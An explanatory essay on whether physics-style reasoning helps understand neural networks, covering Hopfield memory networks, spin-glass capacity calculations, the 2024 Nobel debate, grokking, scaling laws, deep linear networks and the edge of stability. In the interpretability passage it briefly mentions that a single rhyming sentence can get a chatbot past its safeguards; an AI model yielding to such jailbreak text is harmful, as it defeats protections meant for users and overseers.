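# Is physics-style reasoning a productive way to understand neural networks?

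## How physicists came to study neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Image classifiers, chatbots and most of what is now called artificial intelligence run on such networks. Physicists have studied them since the early 1980s, mostly in the way they study magnets and gases. They build simplified models, take limits, write equations in a few variables and check the results against experiment, and they put less weight on rigorous proof than mathematicians do. Researchers disagree about whether this physics-style reasoning is productive. Some expect it to yield a science of neural networks. Others reply that trial, measurement and scale produced the networks that work, and that the equations have added little.

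### Training a network with one weight

Neural networks are made of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In a feedforward network, the basic design today, neurons are arranged in layers, and signals run from an input layer through hidden layers to an output. The largest networks have trillions of weights, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024).

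Suppose that a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, which starts at 1. In the only training example, the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. The network outputs 2. The loss measures how wrong the output is. Here it is the square of the difference, which is 16. The slope of the loss as w changes, found with calculus, is −16 at this point, so a small increase in w lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by the size of the slope times a fixed number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises by 1.6 to 2.6, and then the procedure repeats.

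| Step | Weight w | Output for input 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001 |

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting someone chooses before training. A bad choice can ruin the run. At 0.3, the first step takes w from 1 to 5.8, well past the right value of 3. The loss nearly doubles, to about 31, and every later step raises it further.

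A network must generalize, which means performing well on examples outside its training data, so a low training loss is not enough. The single training example here fits both "multiply by three" and "add four". For the input 5, the trained network gives almost 15, which is right only if the rule behind the data is "multiply by three".

Large networks train in the same way, with a slope for every weight. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes by repeatedly applying the chain rule from calculus. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, every gradient and the output of every neuron at every step, and they conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. The field has plenty of data about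 networks but lacks a simple description of what a network with billions of weights does and why training produced that behavior.

### Toy models, limits, closed forms and universality

Physicists usually begin with a toy model, a simplified system that keeps one feature of the real one and that a theorist can understand completely. The classic example is the Ising model of a magnet. It replaces each atom with an arrow, or spin, that points up or down, and keeps only the tendency of neighbouring spins to line up. The model leaves out almost everything else about iron, but its two-dimensional version still becomes magnetic below a definite temperature.

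The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, shows how a limit can be useful. It relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas whose molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but real gases approach the law as they thin out, and ordinary air obeys it to well within one percent. The counterpart for neural networks is the infinite-width limit, in which the number of neurons per layer grows without bound. Halverson (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI*, derives an exact solution for gradient descent in that limit. He says the limit's main drawback is that, in its simplest version, the hidden layers learn no features of the data.

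Such an exact solution is called a closed form, an explicit formula that can be evaluated directly, without running a simulation. The period of a pendulum on small swings, 2π√(L/g), is a closed form. Three stars orbiting one another have no usable general formula, so astronomers compute their paths step by step. The one-weight network above does have a closed form. After t steps at learning rate η, the weight is w = 3 − 2(1 − 8η)ᵗ. This formula reproduces the table and also shows that training converges for any learning rate below 0.25 and fails above it, which the table alone does not establish.

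The last term is universality, which means that the same behaviour appears in systems whose details differ. Sound, for example, travels through air, water and steel, although the forces between the molecules are quite different in each. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used sound waves to justify a very crude model of the brain. He reasoned that if large collections of neurons have similarly robust collective properties, a theorist can find them without modelling the neurons accurately.

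### Hopfield's memory network

John Hopfield had worked on crystals and semiconductors before he turned to proteins and then to brains. "I kept doing the same things and the fields moved past me," he told his colleague William Bialek. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proposed on-off model neurons in 1943, and Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, names several physicists who connected them with magnetic spins in the 1970s. In 1982, Hopfield made progress by studying a special case in which the connection from neuron i to neuron j has the same strength as the connection from j to i. Real synapses do not obey this rule, but it makes it possible to define an energy for the whole network.

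Each of the N neurons in Hopfield's model is either on (1) or off (0) and is connected to every other neuron. The neurons update one at a time, in random order. A neuron switches on if the total input from its active neighbours is positive and off if it is negative. Hopfield defined the energy as E = −½ Σ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ, where Vᵢ is the state of neuron i and Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between i and j. Under the update rule, every switch lowers E, so the network eventually reaches a local minimum of E and stays there.

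Storing a memory then means creating an energy valley at the pattern to be remembered. For each pattern, Hopfield's rule adds 1 to the connection between two neurons that agree in the pattern and subtracts 1 where they differ. With three neurons and the pattern on, on, off, the first two neurons get a connection of +1, and both get −1 to the third. If the network starts from a fragment, with only the first neuron on, the second receives +1 and switches on, while the third receives a negative input and stays off. This completes the pattern and lowers the energy from 0 to −1.

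Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 neurons. With 100 neurons and 5 random patterns, recall was almost always exact. With 15 patterns, the network recalled about half of them with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns. He estimated from these simulations and a rough argument about noise that a network could store at most about 0.15 patterns per neuron. He had assumed symmetric connections in his energy argument, but when he tried random connections without that symmetry, the 30-neuron network still mostly settled into a few stable states.

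### The capacity calculation

The paper drew many physicists into the subject. Eytan Domany of the Weizmann Institute, quoted in Physics Today, describes his profession as "versatile, curious, and arrogant—in a positive way". The problem suited physicists because the Hopfield network has the same mathematical form as a spin glass, a magnetic material in which some pairs of spins favour pointing the same way and others favour opposite ways. No arrangement satisfies every pair, and the energy has many local minima. Physicists had just spent a decade learning how to do calculations on such systems.

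In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) applied those methods to Hopfield's model. They took the limit in which the number of neurons and the number of patterns both go to infinity at a fixed ratio. They then used the replica method, a spin-glass technique, to reduce the network to equations for a few averages. The most important average is the overlap between the state of the network and a stored pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for no resemblance. Recall fails abruptly, much as water freezes abruptly, when the number of patterns per neuron passes 0.138. Just below that ratio the overlap is still 0.967, so only about 1.5% of the neurons are in the wrong state. Above it, the only solutions have zero overlap, and the network can no longer recall the stored patterns.

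The calculation also resolved an apparent contradiction. Two other researchers had proved that a network of N neurons can store only up to N/(2 ln N) patterns with exact stability, or about 72 for a thousand neurons, while Hopfield's estimate was about 150. Amit and colleagues showed that both results hold, since the smaller limit is for recall without any errors and the larger one allows a few. They also found a second threshold, at 0.051 patterns per neuron. Below it, the memories are the deepest valleys in the landscape. Between 0.051 and 0.138, states that resemble no memory are deeper, but recall still works because a network that starts near a memory falls into the nearest valley.

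The derivation was not rigorous. At zero temperature the solution had a negative entropy, which is physically impossible. The three physicists pointed this out themselves, argued that the effect on the memory states was tiny, and acknowledged that the true threshold might be slightly above 0.138. They were satisfied that the number agreed with Hopfield's simulations, though mathematicians would not have gone that far without a proof.

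A formula fixed the connections in Hopfield's network, so there was no training. In papers from 1987 and 1988, Elizabeth Gardner instead treated the connections as unknowns and computed what fraction of all possible sets of weights would keep every pattern stable. In *The space of interactions in neural networks*, Mézard (1989) pays tribute to her and recounts that this fraction shrinks as patterns are added, reaching zero at two patterns per neuron when the weights can take any value. No learning rule, including any not yet invented, can exceed this limit, which is about fourteen times the capacity of Hopfield's rule. Known algorithms could already reach it. For weights restricted to +1 and −1, the limit was still unknown when Mézard wrote.

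Physicists extended Gardner's method from storage to learning from examples and used it to compute what typically happens. This was a distinct subject because computer scientists had mostly proved worst-case bounds.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize

Geoffrey Hinton came to the field from psychology and artificial intelligence. He and Terrence Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield's, gave the Hopfield network a temperature, so that it sometimes moved to a higher-energy state, and added hidden neurons that don't directly represent any part of the data. They called this network the Boltzmann machine, after Ludwig Boltzmann, a founder of statistical physics. It could learn the common features of a set of examples and generate new ones, but too slowly for most practical purposes.

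In October 2024 Hopfield and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Press release*, 2024). Some physicists were baffled. The astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*, found it "hard to see that this is a physics discovery", and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder assigned the work to computer science. Others thought the complaint was misplaced. Szell, Ma and Sinatra, physicists who had moved into data science, had studied the role of the laureates' papers in physics. They replied in Nature with the letter "Was the Nobel prize for physics? Yes — not that it matters", reprinted by NERDS (2024), a research group in Copenhagen.

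The two sides define physics differently. If physics is the study of only the natural world, it excludes artificial networks. Francesca Mignacco of Princeton told Physics Today that disciplines differ in their "methods and mindsets", and by that standard the capacity calculation is physics.

It is harder to say how much of today's technology descends from this work. Modern networks are trained by backpropagation, which Hinton helped develop with the cognitive scientist David Rumelhart and which uses ordinary calculus. In the 2000s Hinton used a restricted form of the Boltzmann machine to prepare networks of more than a few layers for training, and this started the wave of research called deep learning. Within a few years, faster processors had made the preparation unnecessary. Hinton's former student Graham Taylor thinks it is arguable whether those processors would have arrived in the field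 without that method, but he credits the excitement around it with bringing in new students. On that account, physics contributed to the origins of modern AI, but it is much less clear that modern AI still relies on it.

### Physicists in AI laboratories

Many physicists have since moved into the companies that build the largest networks. The Chinese journalist 周 (2026) traces several of their careers in *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* ("The AI leaders of this generation all studied physics"). At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the chief executive Dario Amodei took his first degree in physics, the chief science officer Jared Kaplan was a professor of theoretical physics, and the chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote his doctorate on quantum gravity. In 2020, while McCandlish and Amodei were at OpenAI, all three co-wrote a well-known paper on scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's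 error to its size, data and computing power. About two-thirds of Anthropic's first fifteen or so employees had physics doctorates, according to its president, Daniela Amodei, and the company had a recruitment scheme known internally as the "Physicist Pipeline". Dario Amodei put the number of physicists there at 30 to 40 in 2023. Physicists have also joined other laboratories, including Misha Laskin, who studied theoretical physics in Chicago and worked at Google DeepMind before he co-founded Reflection AI.

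Headcounts like these are weak evidence about the value of physics itself. Daniela Amodei described the pipeline as finding clever, quantitative people and then teaching them machine learning, which a company could do without using any equations from physics.

Universities and foundations back the subject more directly. In 2025 the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, launched a Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, directed by the Stanford theorist Surya Ganguli and funded with up to $2 million a year for four years. It plans to treat AI "as a complex physical system", and its members include the computer scientist Yann LeCun as well as physicists. OneNeuro (2025), a neuroscience initiative at Johns Hopkins University, describes the collaboration's aim as a new field of science, "the physics of learning". The US National Science Foundation supports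 an Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, to which Halverson belongs. The 2024 Brain Prize, a neuroscience award, went to three physicists of the older generation, Larry Abbott, Sejnowski and Sompolinsky (Pérez-Vicente, 2025, *Nobel prize in physics 2024*).

### The positions in dispute

Five views recur in the debate over the value of this work, and some people hold more than one. The most modest is that physicists' habits of thought, such as making rough estimates and looking for the few variables that matter, help in AI research whether or not any physics carries over. Simon and colleagues go much further and expect a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. A third group reports exact mathematical structure inside trained networks, in some cases an algorithm that a person can write down. Engineering pragmatists answer that testing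 what works is enough, or better than theory, for building and controlling neural networks. Pragmatic interpretability is the view that researchers studying how networks work should choose concrete tasks and count a result as progress only if it measurably helps with them.

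## The view that physicists' habits of thought are useful in AI research

A laboratory could gain from hiring physicists even if nobody ever finds a mathematical theory of neural networks. On this view, the ways physicists learn to approach complicated systems suit networks, which are easy to measure but hard to describe. In *A Good ML Theory is Like Physics*, the physicist Ziming Liu (2023) concedes that experimentalists and engineers deserve most of the credit for recent progress in machine learning. He thinks physics can help them with its tools, but more with its mindset.

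### The habits, with examples from AI

Liu's main example is grokking, a network's sudden success on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. In the run he describes, the network memorized its training data within about 100 steps but did not generalize until between 5,000 and 10,000 steps. Liu looked for a single variable that would track this change. He ruled out the number of weights, which stays fixed during training, and settled on the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which measures how large the weights are overall. It rose while the network memorized and fell when the network began to generalize.

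Physicists also like to move quickly between theory and experiment, and Liu used the weight norm to make a prediction he could test. Once a network fits its training data, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so only weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, still pushes the weights in a consistent direction. The time the norm needs to fall from the memorizing level to the generalizing level should therefore be inversely proportional to that fraction, so doubling the weight decay should halve the delay. Liu thought this sounded too good to be true, but his experiments confirmed it. He then started networks with weights at 0.8 times the usual size and held the norm constant during training, and the delay disappeared. This intervention is better evidence than the first correlation that the norm contributes to the delay rather than being a symptom,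 though it comes from small networks on artificial tasks.

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, Roberts, a theoretical physicist who now works at OpenAI, says the same tight loop is one reason physicists take naturally to AI. The loop is faster in AI than in most of physics because experiments on networks are cheap and quick, as Simon and colleagues remind newcomers to the field.

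Physicists have an older habit of solving a simplified case completely, as in the capacity calculation for Hopfield's network. Zdeborová (2020), in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*, called on physicists to take up the open questions about deep networks. In *Understanding machine learning via solvable models*, she describes her own research, which is to find simple feedforward networks that a theorist can solve and to study how data, network design and training procedure interact in them.

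AI researchers can simplify the data as well as the model, which gives them an advantage over physicists. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), Liu recalls a student studying a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. The model behaved oddly when trained on a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The student reproduced the behaviour with a very simple network and two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the cause was the same. Liu advised keeping the full network and cutting the data to ten images, one per class. He tells the story as a lesson in method and does not report a result.

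*Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), by the physicist Surya Ganguli, gives a good example of the habit of checking limits. It considers why gradient descent might not get stuck at a high loss, as a ball rolling down a hilly landscape can get stuck in a high valley. The ball moves in two dimensions, while a large network has billions of weights, and a point is a local minimum only if the loss rises in every direction from it. Suppose, very crudely, that at a level point each direction is independently as likely to curve up as down. With two directions, one level point in four is a minimum. With 100 directions, only about one in 10³⁰ is, and nearly all the others are saddle points, from which the loss falls in some direction. In real networks the directions are not independent, and minima become common near the bottom of the landscape. Ganguli claims only that this picture may help explain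 why networks reach a low training loss at all.

Finally, physicists accept approximation where a mathematician would want proof. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts "math-like" theory with "physics-like" theory, which gives up some rigour to describe more closely the large models that break the usual assumptions of proofs. Scaling laws are the best-known result of this attitude. Kaplan and his colleagues found theirs by fitting curves to measurements. The laws motivated very large investments in computing, although by Ganguli's account a theoretical explanation of how language models improve with more data has emerged only recently. This is good evidence for the modest view, since the habit was useful for years without the theory.

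Ganguli wants understanding as well as useful curves. He borrows a test from Richard Feynman, who suggested that we understand a system if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. The formula for the one-weight network passes this test because it shows which learning rates will fail before anyone tries them. Physicists who study fluids have exact solutions for special cases and a series of rougher methods for the rest, and they know when to use each. Ganguli hopes for a similar hierarchy of descriptions for AI systems and expects it to lead to more robust networks, but so far this is only a research plan.

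Lauren Greenspan, who writes about physics and AI safety, listed physicists' strengths for a 2025 hackathon that invited them to work on safety problems. Her list overlaps a good deal with Liu's, but she adds handling uncertainty and a sense of scale, which means judging when to describe a system by its parts and when by its collective behaviour. A gas can be described by its molecules or by its temperature and pressure. Nobody yet knows whether neural networks have equivalents of temperature and pressure, or what they would be.

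### Roberts's counting argument

In a 2021 essay, Roberts tried to explain why habits of thought developed for studying magnets and gases should work on neural networks. His argument consists mostly of counting.

In the most general theory of a physical system with 100 interacting parts, any group of parts may have its own interaction, and someone has to measure the strength of each interaction before the theory predicts anything. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ groups, so at a billion measurements a second, the work would take some 40 trillion years. Physicists don't face this problem because the laws they find are far more restricted.

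| Assumption about the 100 parts | Strengths to measure |
|---|---|
| Any group may interact | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Only pairs interact | 4,950 |
| Only neighbours on a three-dimensional lattice interact | about 300 |
| Neighbours interact, with the same strength everywhere | 1 |

Roberts calls the restriction to small groups sparsity. The restriction to neighbours is locality, and the last row adds the assumption that the laws are the same everywhere. With that assumption, one measurement is enough to fix the theory and predict everything else about the system. In the first row, the theory is a look-up table, so the result of one experiment doesn't help predict the next.

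Learning from examples has the same problem. There are 2⁹, or 512, possible black-and-white images of three by three pixels. If each can be labelled "cat" or "not cat", there are 2⁵¹² possible rules, or about 10¹⁵⁴, compared with around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A learner that has seen the labels of 511 images still has two rules left, which disagree about the last image, and it has no reason to prefer either. This is a case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Learning works in practice because real problems are not drawn at random from all possible ones. Cats have whiskers and pointed ears, so the label of one picture carries information about the next. Roberts concludes that physics and machine learning are both possible because the world has a sparse structure, and that physicists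 have long experience in exploiting it.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Physicists have direct evidence for locality, because an experiment on the Moon does not disturb one on Earth. For networks, the only evidence is that they learn. This implies that their data have some structure, but not that the structure is local, that it involves only small groups, or that a person could write it down.

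The analogy holds closely in some networks. An image network can pass the same small filter over every part of a picture, which builds in locality and the assumption that the same rules apply everywhere. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, connecting every pixel to every neuron in a layer of equal size takes more than a million weights, while a shared filter of three by three takes nine. Computer scientists have built such networks since the 1980s. Physicists later had a key role in developing networks that respect other symmetries, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025), a report on how these sciences and AI help each other. But the transformer, the design behind current language models, lets each word draw on any earlier word in the passage, so the models where locality in the physicist's sense would now be most useful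 don't have it.

Roberts recognizes that a network's weights are not sparse. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and a list of their values explains nothing. He proposes changing variables to describe how the network's outputs on different training examples depend on one another. In general, the number of quantities needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. In the infinite-width limit, it grows only as about the square, so 100 examples need about 10,000 quantities instead of 2¹⁰⁰. That limit rules out feature learning, so Roberts adds only the first correction for finite width, which restores some feature learning and raises the count to about the fourth power of the number of examples, or 100 million for 100 examples.

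The calculation also shows why the limit fails. The corrections grow with depth, so the variable that matters is the ratio of depth to width. Taking the width to infinity at a fixed depth sets this ratio to zero, and the network then behaves as if it were not deep at all. The limit's failure was useful because it revealed the importance of this ratio.

Even so, the description is sparse only compared with the worst case. For a million training examples, the fourth power is 10²⁴, trillions of times the number of weights in GPT-3. Roberts does not propose to list these quantities, since his equations generate them layer by layer. But in physics, the sparse theory ends up with only a handful of numbers, or even one. His essay gives a reason to look for simple structure in networks and a method for doing so, but it does not show that the structure is simple enough to find.

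### Tycho Brahe and the conference paper

Liu has since become less satisfied with how the field collects its facts. Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, places AI at the stage of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later found laws in those records, and Isaac Newton explained the laws. Liu thinks that talk of a Newtonian mechanics of AI is premature, and that even the observations are primitive, because most researchers only tune their networks for a few performance scores. Scaling laws let the field build better systems without understanding them. He calls this missing understanding "cognitive debt", because somebody will still have to do the work that was skipped.

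孟醒, writing for the investment firm 5Y Capital in *物理背景为何在AI前沿占据主导？* (2026) ("Why do physics backgrounds dominate at the AI frontier?"), reads the same history differently and compares the fitting of scaling laws to Kepler's fitting of orbits, which puts AI one stage further on. Both views can be right, because the laws for a network's overall error are fairly well established, while there are few comparable laws for what happens inside the network.

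Liu puts much of the blame on publication culture. He says a paper needs either a strong gain in performance or a good story. A good story is either a phenomenon that appears in many settings, which takes a lot of work to establish, or a surprise such as grokking, which nobody can plan for. Researchers casually discard observations that fit neither kind, including many that Liu found fascinating. He proposes studying toy models that run on an ordinary processor, measuring them in as many ways as possible, and publishing partial results as blog posts. One researcher might then report a phenomenon, another connect it with something seen elsewhere, and a third find a theory that explains it.

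His evidence is his own experience, which offers support for both sides. Two of his grokking papers won prominent places at leading machine learning conferences, and in 2023 he took this as a sign that the field appreciates physics-like work. A later paper of his on scaling was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, in 2025. However, he says he spends an inordinate amount of time packaging such results as stories. No one knows how much the field loses when observations are discarded, because they leave no record.

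Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, argues that publication culture is a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the subject. He rightly notes that physicists had to build microscopes and telescopes before they could observe what they studied, whereas a network can be inspected from the start. But he undercuts his conclusion by admitting that he has "no clue" how to find simple and useful explanations that connect one level of description with the next, from single neurons up to the behaviour of the whole network. This is close to the central problem of the field, and changing what conferences accept would not solve it.

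Liu agreed with a student who doubted that the method suited every problem, and he answers the title question of *When should I use physics of AI?* (2026) with "When it works." He grants that blind tuning dominated AI research because it was effective, but he bets that the easy gains are gone.

### Training, selection or fashion

The habits on these lists are not unique to physics. Economists build simplified models, engineers fit curves, and all experimental scientists go back and forth between hypotheses and tests. Simon and colleagues note that respected theorists of deep learning come from mathematics, computer science, neuroscience and statistics as well as physics. 孟醒 makes the same point about leading figures in AI: Yann LeCun trained in electrical engineering, and Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever in computer science. Liu accepts that one need not be a physicist to think like one,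 but adds that the best practitioners of machine learning are "physicists at heart". If doing good work is enough to make someone a physicist at heart, no evidence could count against the view.

Roberts makes the narrower and more defensible claim that the methods of physics suit large networks better than those of traditional theoretical computer science. Theoretical computer scientists value theorems, while physicists value a rough model with a quick check. This preference distinguishes physicists from mathematicians, but hardly from other empirical scientists.

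Physicists' success in AI may also have little to do with what physics taught them. Physics degrees are hard, so a laboratory that hires physicists gets people already selected for mathematical ability and persistence. It would see impressive results even if the training itself added nothing. 孟醒 agrees that physics selects strongly, but credits physicists' success to taste and to an outsider's freedom from the field's loyalties. Personal networks also matter. According to 周, Dario Amodei has said that the physicists among Anthropic's founders already knew one another from physics. Hiring physicists has also become fashionable, and 周 has heard of a Chinese internet founder who asks specifically to interview candidates with a physics background.

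When his interviewer asked whether the influx of physicists into AI was coincidence, herd behaviour or real suitability, Roberts in effect said it was all three. He said that physicists who left academia used to go into quantitative finance, and later into data science. This history is equally consistent with physicists having general skills and with clever people following interesting, well-paid work.

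A fair test would compare physicists with equally able colleagues from other fields who do the same work in the same laboratory. Neither Roberts nor 孟醒 makes this comparison. They rely on testimony and lists of successful people, which leave out the physicists who moved into AI and achieved little. Particular results, such as Liu's prediction about grokking, are better evidence that the habits work, but they do not show that a statistician would have missed the same relation.

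### What physicists bring with them

Greenspan is sympathetic to physics but is also its most useful critic here. She warns that theorists overvalue simplicity and tend to treat everything as a Gaussian, the bell curve that describes the sum of many small independent effects. Some evidence supports this complaint. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs of an untrained network do become exactly Gaussian, but this simplification comes with a loss of feature learning. Physicists found this problem themselves and worked out corrections.

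Greenspan's deeper worry is that physicists' intuitions may work in physics because they rest on centuries of established physics. A physicist knows from long experience when it is safe to neglect air resistance, but nobody has comparable experience with neural networks. Words such as "universality" and "locality" may also lose their exact meaning when applied to networks, so that people mistake an analogy for a law. She still thinks the physicist's balance of rigour and estimation is about right for AI research, but she advises against adopting one discipline's standards too early and would rather see many approaches at once.

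In safety work, a preference for a few simple variables could do harm. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) contrasts a biological style of research, which catalogues a network's many parts, with a physical style, which looks for general principles, and argues that the physical style deserves more attention. One reader objected that safety failures are often narrow. If a single rhyming sentence can get past a chatbot's safeguards, a variable that averages over millions of weights will miss the event that matters. The author replied that the detailed work is also useful and that the physical approach should complement it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection for anyone who hopes to certify a model as safe from a few averages.

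## The view that a mechanics of learning is possible

Simon and thirteen colleagues, mostly recent PhDs, think a Newtonian mechanics of AI has already begun to emerge, while Liu thinks talk of one is premature. Their paper, published in April 2026 and revised in November, is the strongest current statement of the view that physics will contribute a theory of neural networks as well as good habits for studying them.

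Daniel Kunin and Jamie Simon are the two lead authors. Kunin explained the name "learning mechanics" in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research. Training moves a network through the space of its possible weights, and physicists have spent centuries working out how to describe movement.

### What the theory would have to do

Simon and colleagues expect a mathematical theory that describes how networks change during training, what their hidden layers represent, what their final weights are like and how well they perform. It should start from first principles and make numerical predictions that experiments could contradict. Like the theory of gases, it would deal mainly with aggregate quantities, such as the loss, and with what typically happens, and it wouldn't have to follow every weight.

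Kunin wants such a theory because engineers control a network only indirectly. They choose the data, architecture and hyperparameters, and training then produces the network, whereas the designer of a bridge decides its shape directly. This makes it hard to predict how a choice will affect the trained network.

The evidence comes under five headings, each with a counterpart in physics.

| Evidence | Example from neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
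|---|---|---|
| Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Networks become simpler in certain limits | Infinite width | The ideal gas law |
| Simple laws connect aggregate measurements | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | The laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm |
| Theorists can separate the effects of hyperparameters | Transfer of learning rates from small networks to large ones | The Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow will be smooth or turbulent |
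| Different networks behave alike | Similar internal representations in vision and language networks | Fluids and magnets that behave alike near a critical point |

The list began at a retreat as advice to young researchers. The group later decided that each piece of advice had enough successes behind it to count as evidence. Kunin told Imbue that they picked the approaches they found most promising and did not try to review the whole field. A survey that included failed approaches would probably be less encouraging.

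The evidence is also of different kinds. Scaling laws are measured regularities, which give researchers a reason to look for a theory but are not themselves a theory. The exact solutions are theory, but they describe simplified networks. Two results illustrate what the programme has achieved so far: a complete solution of a toy model, and a law that researchers first measured in real networks and then partly explained.

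### How a deep linear network learns

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear functions. Each layer only multiplies and adds, so several layers can compute only what one layer could, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. Training is still complicated, because the output depends on products of weights from different layers. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives a closed-form solution for how such a network learns.

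Suppose a network with one hidden layer learns the properties of various plants and animals. Plants differ from animals in many properties, while a robin differs from a canary in few. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns like these, each with a strength s. Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and that the starting weights line up with the patterns so that the patterns don't interfere with one another. Each pattern then involves only two numbers, a for the connection from the input to the hidden layer and b for the connection from the hidden layer to the output. The network has learned the pattern when the product ab equals s.

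The error for one pattern is ½(s − ab)². Its slope is −b(s − ab) as a changes and −a(s − ab) as b changes. If the learning rate is small, the steps of gradient descent blend into continuous motion:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t counts training steps and τ is one divided by the learning rate. Now let u = ab, the strength the network has learned so far. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b are equal, a² + b² is 2u, and the two equations become one:

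τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows until it runs out of food. Growth is slow at first because u is small, and it stops when u reaches s. To find how long learning takes, rearrange the equation as dt = τ du/[2u(s − u)], split 1/[u(s − u)] into (1/s)[1/u + 1/(s − u)], and integrate from the starting value u₀:

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

When a pattern is half learned, u and s − u are equal and cancel, so the time taken is very nearly (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀) for small u₀. With u₀ = 0.001, that is about 1.04τ for a pattern of strength 4 and about 3.45τ for a pattern of strength 1.

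| Time | Learned strength of the pattern with s = 4 | Learned strength of the pattern with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| τ | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 5τ | 4.00 | 0.96 |

The network learns the strong pattern almost completely before it makes visible progress on the weak one. The loss therefore drops, levels off and drops again, as it often does in real networks. The formula also shows that smaller starting weights make the plateau longer. If u₀ is a thousand times smaller, the pattern of strength 1 takes twice as long to reach half strength.

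The assumption that a equals b is reasonable when both start small. By the two equations above, a² and b² grow at the same rate, so a² − b² never changes and stays tiny while a and b grow. Saxe and colleagues traced this conservation to Noether's theorem, which physicists use to derive the conservation of energy and momentum from symmetries. The symmetry here is that doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have since found similar conserved quantities in nonlinear networks, and the randomness of ordinary training breaks their conservation only weakly.

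Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items arranged in a family tree, each with a thousand features. The formula was a reasonable approximation even though the networks started from small random weights, which do not line up with the patterns. It was also close for a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem. Later researchers have often seen nonlinear networks learn simple functions before complicated ones. The deep linear network provides an exact mechanism for that tendency, but this does not prove that language models learn the same way. Simon and colleagues say that finding a general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its data is an open problem.

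### The edge of stability

The one-weight network failed to train at any learning rate above 0.25. The same reasoning works for any loss shaped like a parabola. Let x be the signed distance from the minimum and λ the curvature, so that the loss is ½λx² and its slope is λx. A step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes x to x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x. When λ exceeds 2/η, the factor 1 − ηλ is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. The one-weight loss has a curvature of 8, so training fails when η exceeds 2/8, or 0.25.

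The loss of a real network curves differently in different directions, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. Standard theory assumed that training works because the sharpness stays below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tested this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) by measuring the sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples and nothing is random. In one run, a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons learned to classify 5,000 small photographs at a learning rate η of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness climbed to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction, more widely each time, as the calculation for a parabola predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. But the loss kept falling over the long run,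 with many small rises, while the sharpness stayed at about 200.

They named the climb progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate partway through a run, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began to climb again and levelled off at the new threshold. They found the same behaviour in eleven small image classifiers of different designs, a transformer trained on text, and deep linear networks.

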